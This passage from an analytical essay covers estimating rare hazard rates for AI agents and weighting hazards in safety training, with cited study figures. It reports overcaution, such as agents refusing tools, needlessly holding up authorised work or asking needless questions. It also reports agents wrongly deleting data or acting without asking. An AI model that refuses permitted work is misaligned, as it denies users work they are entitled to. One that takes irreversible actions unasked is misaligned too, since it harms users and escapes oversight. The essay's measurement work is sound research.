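In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to driverless cars. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. They assumed that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles.

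A standard calculation that uses no prior knowledge requires 275 million miles of driving. If engineers start out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If they are only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million, so using prior knowledge doesn't always reduce the mileage needed.

Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles, and the company replaces it with version B. The further miles that B must drive depend on how sure the engineers are that B is no worse. The requirement depends only on the number of miles multiplied by the target rate, so the figures carry over to an agent that must show fewer than one severe failure in 10,000 tasks:

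| Confidence that B is no worse | Further clean miles for the car | Further clean tasks for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,100 |
| 80% | 170 million | 18,500 |
| No use of earlier knowledge | 275 million | 30,000 |

The agent column is still based on 90% prior confidence that the old version was 100 times better than the target, a figure few agent developers could defend.

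A one-percent doubt requires 19 million miles, more than a quarter of what A needed. With a 20% doubt, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, because the strong engineering case was for A and applies to B only through the claim that B is no worse. A longer record for A doesn't always help. If A's record becomes extremely good, the worst-case explanation is that A was exceptionally safe and B isn't, and the number of miles B needs starts to rise again. The credit given for a predecessor's record therefore depends at least as much on the case for improvement as on the record's length.

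### Rates too low for any sample

Some hazards are so rare that neither a pilot nor a replay will contain any. A developer can then sample the likeliest places more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a cheap filter flags 1% of logged tasks as risky, and reviewers read 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged tasks. Reweighting then works as it did for the pilot's user types. The *importance weights*, true share divided by sampled share, are 1%/50% = 0.02 for flagged tasks and 99%/50% = 1.98 for the others. If reviewers find ten hazards, all in flagged tasks, the estimated frequency is

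(10 × 0.02) / 10,000 = 2 per 100,000

A uniform sample of 10,000 tasks would probably have contained no hazards. But targeted sampling works well only if the developer knows which tasks are likely to be hazardous, because a single hazard among the unflagged tasks would have raised the estimate to about 22 per 100,000.

Researchers have applied the same idea to a model's answers, which helps with the failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more common. They sample answers from this version and multiply each harmful one by

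probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The average over all the samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the team matched the estimates from ordinary sampling. They could also measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

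The same study shows why a single try per question is weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Harmless rewording of a question could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so precise estimates for a fixed list of questions don't show how the model will respond to users' own wording.

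Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go beyond the questions in the test. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance p that the model's answer to it shows the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the queries most likely to cause a failure, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the model's failure probability is one in a million at the cutoff for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 at the cutoff for the top 0.1%. The logarithm of the failure probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third with a tenfold increase in rarity. If it keeps doing so, the top query in 10,000 will fail 0.2% of the time, and the top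 query in 100,000 will fail 1.7%.

When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts are precise enough to warn that a failure is likely to appear after launch, but not to plan how many reviewers to hire.

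The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions. Angell and colleagues report that their more efficient estimates can be used for similar forecasts of average and worst-case harm on new queries.

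Other methods estimate the probability of even rarer outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that targeted sampling of inputs fails if nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. It instead fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and uses that to calculate the probability of the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and notes that such estimates can be biased when parts of the activations are uncorrelated but still depend on each other. Both papers predict a single token (a word or piece of a word), which is a much simpler event than a destructive action after 200 tool calls.

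### Updating after launch

Once the new agent is in use, its own record starts to replace the proxies. If a hazard is common and a grader can label it across all traffic, the first day of data may outweigh everything the developer collected before launch. The earlier evidence matters for longer when people have to confirm each case by hand.

Reznik shows that if the new agent's rate is constant, the old data need no further discount as new data arrive, because their share of the total shrinks anyway. But real rates drift, as OpenAI's weekly chat data showed, and then the agent's own early record goes out of date too. A simple remedy is to multiply both the events and the exposure by a factor below 1 before adding each week's counts. Suppose the developer starts with the 14.5 events in 8.5 thousand tasks from the example, uses a factor of 0.8, and finds 6 situations in a random review of 2,000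 tasks:

(0.8 × 14.5 + 6) / (0.8 × 8.5 + 2) = 17.6 / 8.8 = 2.0 per 1,000

If 2 thousand tasks are reviewed every week, the total exposure settles at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 thousand tasks, so the estimate is based on about five weeks' worth of data. A factor lower than 0.8 makes the estimate respond faster to changes but also makes it noisier.

To catch a sudden change, such as the effect of a new connector that gives the agent access to shared drives, the developer can predict next week's count. The current estimate implies about 4 situations in the next 2,000 tasks and, allowing for uncertainty about the rate, less than a 1% chance of 11 or more. If the count is that high, the developer should look for a cause and, if there is one, discard most of the older evidence. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could show that a model is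 getting close to a failure.

Harm often comes to light late, so the most recent weeks look safer than they were. If half of all wrongful deletions are reported to the developer within a week, and last week's ten million tasks have produced 12 reports so far, the rate is about 2.4 per million rather than 1.2. In the gamma calculation, the developer adds the 12 events but only five million tasks of exposure, then adds the other five million as later reports arrive. The developer must estimate the share of deletions reported within a week from past delays, and that share can change. News coverage of one incident may prompt customers to report others sooner, which would look like a rise in the rate.

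The developer should keep the original forecast unchanged and score it, including its range. Suppose a review of 20,000 tasks after launch finds 44 hazardous situations, or 2.2 per 1,000. The forecast that discounted replay to a tenth was wrong by a factor of 1.3, and the one that gave replay full weight was wrong by a factor of 2.3. These errors are similar in size, but a count of exactly 44 had a probability of about 2% under the discounted forecast and about one in 70,000 under the full-weight forecast, whose range was far too narrow. A score based on the logarithm of these probabilities, like the one Williams and colleagues used, penalises that overconfidence.

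The result also helps to set the next discount. The real rate was 2.75 times the replayed one, and Reznik's formula would have given a weight of only about 0.02 for an error of that size.

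## Whether accurate frequencies matter when training oversamples hazards

If a developer uses a forecast to decide how many reviewers to assign, an error of a factor of two will lead it to assign the wrong number. The same error may make no difference in training, because the estimate only sets how much weight hazardous situations get relative to ordinary work.

Developers make hazards far more common in training than they will be in use, because the agent would otherwise see too few to learn from. Suppose one task in 1,000 is hazardous and the agent fails in 3% of its attempts at hazardous tasks. At the natural rate, 10,000 training tasks contain ten hazards. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the better attempts, so it learns nothing from a task if every attempt scores the same. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang,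 Yin et al., 2026) used eight attempts per task to train an agent that operates a desktop computer. With eight attempts, only about 22% of the hazards would produce both a failure and a success, so the agent could learn from about two hazards in 10,000 tasks. If hazards made up 20% of the mix, it could learn from about 430.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a separate safety model to teach its Beam model. Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the safety model's reinforcement learning, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. The company dropped tasks that the safety model already handled reliably.

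### The weight that undoes oversampling

Without a correction, a 20% share prepares the agent for a world in which every fifth task is dangerous. Importance weights correct for this in the same way as for a targeted sample of logged tasks. For a true rate of 0.1%, the weights are

hazards: 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005

everything else: 0.999 / 0.8 ≈ 1.25

The 2,000 hazards in 10,000 training tasks then have a total weight of 10, the same as at the natural rate. But the agent learns from 2,000 different examples instead of ten, so what it learns depends much less on chance.

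If the developer wrongly believes that the rate is 1%, the hazards' weight rises from 0.005 to 0.05, while the weight of the other tasks barely changes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a needless question and 500 for a wrong deletion. Each wrong deletion in training then counts for 0.05 × 500 = 25 instead of 2.5. The right frequency with a penalty of 5,000 would also give 25. Only the product of weight and penalty affects training, so getting the frequency wrong by a factor of ten shifts the balance between caution and ordinary work as much as getting the penalty wrong by the same factor.

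This limits how much accuracy is worth pursuing, since few developers could estimate the cost of a deleted database to within a factor of 10. If the cost is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the frequency by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 11. Knowing the frequency exactly would only reduce that to 10.

Leaving out the weights is a much larger error. Relative to other tasks, hazards are about 250 times as common in the training mix as in use, so training without them has the same effect as raising the penalty for a wrong deletion from 500 to 125,000.

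### When the frequency makes no difference

Even an error of that size can be harmless. In a case like the missing virtual machines, the agent can see that the names don't match. A guess would probably be wrong, so the agent should ask, whether this happens once in a thousand tasks or once in a million. More generally, the agent's average result is

Σ p(s) × value of the action it takes in s

where p(s) is the frequency of situation s. If the agent can choose its action in each situation separately, it does best by making every value as high as possible, and p(s) has no effect on which action that is. This requires the agent to recognise the situation and to have enough capacity to treat it separately from the rest of its work.

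Large neural networks can meet these conditions on some tasks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and made errors on one class count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of pictures that the network labelled as dogs. A network that gets every training example right doesn't have to accept errors on one class to avoid errors on the other, so their relative weights stop mattering.

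This result may not carry over to agents, because developers usually stop training much earlier. The most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their influence on a language model that people typically fine-tune for three or four. Penalising large parameters, a common technique, also restored some of the weights' effect. Changing the number of examples of each class did shift the predictions, and weights meant to correct the shift failed to do so. A developer who raises hazards to 20% of the mix and relies on a weight of 0.005 to cancel the increase could therefore get a more cautious agent than intended.

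Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained much of this pattern in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). They proved that for linear models, if some boundary separates the classes perfectly, the weights affect only how fast training approaches it. If the classes overlap, the weights help determine where the boundary ends up.

### When a hazard looks like ordinary work

For an agent, the classes overlap when a dangerous task and a safe one look the same at the moment of choice. A user might ask it to clear a folder called "tmp". The files are nearly always disposable, but occasionally somebody has kept the only copy of something there, and the agent can't tell. If deleting an only copy is 500 times as bad as asking a question, and a share h of these requests is hazardous, then acting without asking does 500h times as much harm on average as asking. Asking is therefore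 better when h is above 1/500, or 0.2%, provided that the answer prevents the harm.

| True share | Estimated share | The agent | Average cost | Lowest possible cost | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.15% | Acts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | Asks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | Acts | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6% | 0.2% less a little | Acts | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All four estimates are wrong by a factor of about three. The first error doesn't change what the agent does, because the true and estimated shares are both below the threshold. The second makes the agent ask needlessly. The loss from asking too often is never more than the burden of the question, while the loss from asking too little grows with the hazard's frequency. A developer who can't tell which side of the threshold a cue falls on should therefore lean towards asking, as long as people read the questions. Only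 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If questions prevented harm at that rate, asking would be worthwhile only when the hazardous share was above about 1.5%.

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar example. It trained agents to carry out a request, refuse it or check with the user. When a system administrator asked one agent to remove temporary files from an old cache, the agent reasoned that permanent deletion was very sensitive and irreversible. Whether an agent should check with the user before such a deletion depends on how often old cache folders contain something that matters.

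The relevant frequency is the hazard's share of tasks with the same cue, not of all tasks. Oversampling distorts this share if the developer adds dangerous "tmp" folders without adding harmless ones. Training on the 20% mix without weights would lead the agent to ask about any cue that is dangerous more than about once in 125,000 times. Adding harmless look-alikes in the right proportion would correct this.

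*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested a related remedy on chat models learning to refuse certain political requests. Adding benign requests that closely resembled the forbidden ones cut wrongful refusals near the boundary by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points.

Some precautions, such as making a backup at the start of a job, have to be taken before any cue appears. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studied a comparable problem in a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link failed about once in four years, so at least one of the nine links failed on about 0.9% of days, and undelivered traffic brought large penalties. The algorithm raised the failure rate in the simulation to 15.5% and corrected for this with importance weights. It quickly settled on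 an estimate of how well a fixed building plan would perform, while ordinary learning was slow and noisy.

The method assumes the true failure rate is known, but Frank and colleagues expected that learning it from data might be difficult in practice. If the assumed rate were ten times too high, the estimated losses from failures would be roughly ten times too high, which could make spare links seem worth building when they aren't. The failures they studied also occur independently of what the learner does, whereas an agent that searches for credentials creates some of its own hazards.

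### Caution that spreads to ordinary tasks

The balance of hazardous and ordinary situations in the training data may matter more for a small agent than for a large one, because a small model may be unable to treat hazards separately from ordinary situations. When Reflection AI enlarged its safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training data the same, needless refusals fell by 49%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3%.

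During reinforcement learning, Beam's safety model became more cautious about harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Its rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage merged the safety model with a more capable one, which reversed most of the drop in answers to harmless requests (+9.9%) but also about half of the rise in refusals of harmful ones (−4.4%).

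Safety training can make agents less capable as well as more likely to refuse. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 ordinary tasks to five models trained to resist prompt injection. Four of them failed at the first step, before reading any outside content, in 46% to 77% of tasks, compared with 2% to 3% for the versions without this training. Some refused to use their tools, while others mostly produced malformed commands. The fifth model, which used Meta's defence, failed at the first step in only 5% of tasks, so the damage is avoidable.

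The design of the reward can also make an agent over-cautious, and a better frequency estimate wouldn't fix that. In *SafeMCP* (2026), switching to a sparse, all-or-nothing reward left an agent's harm score at 0.19 but lowered its score on benign requests from 0.69 to 0.59.

### Experiments with the share of safety data

Researchers have varied the share of safety examples, mostly in chat models, without finding a proportion that suits every model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data protected the models' abilities but reduced the gain in safety. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a larger safety share made safe behaviour more likely to survive later training, but very high shares did not meaningfully improve immediate safety any further and noticeably reduced usefulness.

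Other results are less regular. *DataRx* (2026) found that adding examples from one safety dataset made models less safe, while a few examples from another improved safety a lot, though adding more sometimes reduced it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Portuguese-language model, reports that needless refusals nearly doubled when general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%. But when only the general share changed, from 10% to 60%, needless refusals varied between 5.4% and 21.2% with no steady trend. The quality of the examples and chance differences between training runs may matter as much as the proportion.

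Kang and colleagues came closest to testing the question on agents. They trained versions of one model for the same number of steps on different mixes:

| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe ways round a hazard | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
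| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Refusals made up only 81 of the 2,740 examples in the full set, or 3%, but accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding attacks. Replacing the examples of safe ways around a hazard with more refusals left attack avoidance about the same and lowered performance on ordinary work by 6.5 percentage points. The kind of safety example mattered more than the total number. However, the measure of avoidance is generous, because it also counts an agent as avoiding an attack if it fails by accident before doing any harm.

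Later training doesn't necessarily erase such lessons. When Kang and colleagues trained the full version further on ordinary tasks, its attack avoidance fell by only two points. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the gain in safety remained after later training for helpfulness. Needless caution might also persist, although neither study measured this.

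No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent with several assumed hazard frequencies and compared both its failures and its needless questions. The theory predicts that these versions would behave alike when the hazard is obvious and differ when it is ambiguous. A test would therefore need both obvious and ambiguous hazards, as well as ordinary tasks to show whether the agent had also become more cautious when there was no hazard.

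### Whether current agents ask too much

Tests of finished models give conflicting results on whether the models are too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) asked models whether a proposed workplace action should go ahead. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held up authorised work in 28.1% of cases and wrongly allowed unsafe work in 1.0%. In the hardest cases, an action looked risky but signed records showed that it had already been cleared.

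*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used more ambiguous scenarios. Ten models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most human annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most annotators would have acted. When three of the models had explicit written rules, they were 97% to 100% accurate, which fits the argument that clear cues are much easier to learn than ambiguous ones.

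Every model in Pochampally's study also stopped to ask less often when doing the work itself than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Serdar and Mertayak's test measures only judgements, so it may overstate how often agents interrupt people in practice. A developer who added ordinary tasks to the training mix because of such a score could end up with an agent that acts without asking when it should ask.

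### Training without a precise frequency

Developers can instead limit the failure rate in each hazardous situation, for example to 0.1%, and train the agent to do as much ordinary work as it can within those limits. By the rule of three, testing a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000 trials without a failure in each situation, but developers don't need to know how often the situation occurs. Kang and colleagues similarly define a reward that gives no credit to an attempt that triggers a hazard, even if it completes the task.

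Such limits work well for obvious hazards, but when a cue is ambiguous, they can force the agent to ask every time. If 0.05% of "tmp" folders contain something valuable, a strict limit on deleting those folders raises the average loss from 0.25 to 1. A developer who sets that limit accepts the increase without having compared the two figures.

A developer can also prepare for the worst frequency in a plausible range. If the hazardous share of "tmp" requests is between 0.05% and 0.3%, acting loses at most 1.5 and asking always loses 1, so a developer who wants the smallest worst-case loss would train the agent to ask. A developer who wants to minimise the largest avoidable loss would train it to act, because acting loses at most 0.5 more than the best choice, while asking can lose 0.75 more. If the top of the range were 0.4%, both rules would favour asking, so the developer still needs an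 honest estimate of the range, though not an exact frequency.

The most practical method may be to adjust the training mix until the agent's measured behaviour is acceptable. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, chose their ratio of harmful to benign agent tasks through pilot experiments. Their three trained models refused 80% to 89% of harmful requests, but the refusal rate for benign requests rose from under 1% to between 2.8% and 12.5%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested a grid of mixes and chose 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to prevent needless refusals.

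Over-caution is easier to measure than rare harm. If an agent asks needlessly in 2% of tasks, replaying 5,000 of its predecessor's tasks will produce about 100 cases, with familiar ambiguous cues appearing in roughly their natural proportions. *AgentBoundary* provides a strict definition for this count. The agent must have failed an authorised, harmless task when a safe next step towards finishing it was available, so cases where stopping was the only safe choice are excluded. Developers can separately measure how often the agent fails in purpose-built hazards.

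Developers still have to decide how many needless questions to accept for each harm prevented. OpenAI described the same trade-off, between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose a change to the training mix adds needless questions in 1% of ordinary tasks and cuts the failure rate in hazardous situations from 3% to 1%. If one failure is as bad as 500 needless questions, the change is worthwhile when more than about one task in 1,000 is hazardous. If the best estimate is one in 50, or one in 50,000, even a tenfold error wouldn't alter the decision. If it is close to one in 1,000, better evidence about the frequency would be worth collecting.

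### Why launch forecasts need the absolute rate

A launch forecast needs accurate situation frequencies. If the estimated frequency of a situation is ten times too high, the predicted number of harms from it will also be ten times too high, even if training with the true frequency would have produced exactly the same agent.

Developers therefore shouldn't use a training weight as a forecast. Some may deliberately assume a high frequency of hazards in training as a safety margin. Raising the penalty for harm has nearly the same effect on training, so they can do that instead and keep the frequency at their best estimate. The people who plan monitoring will then have a figure they can check against real use.
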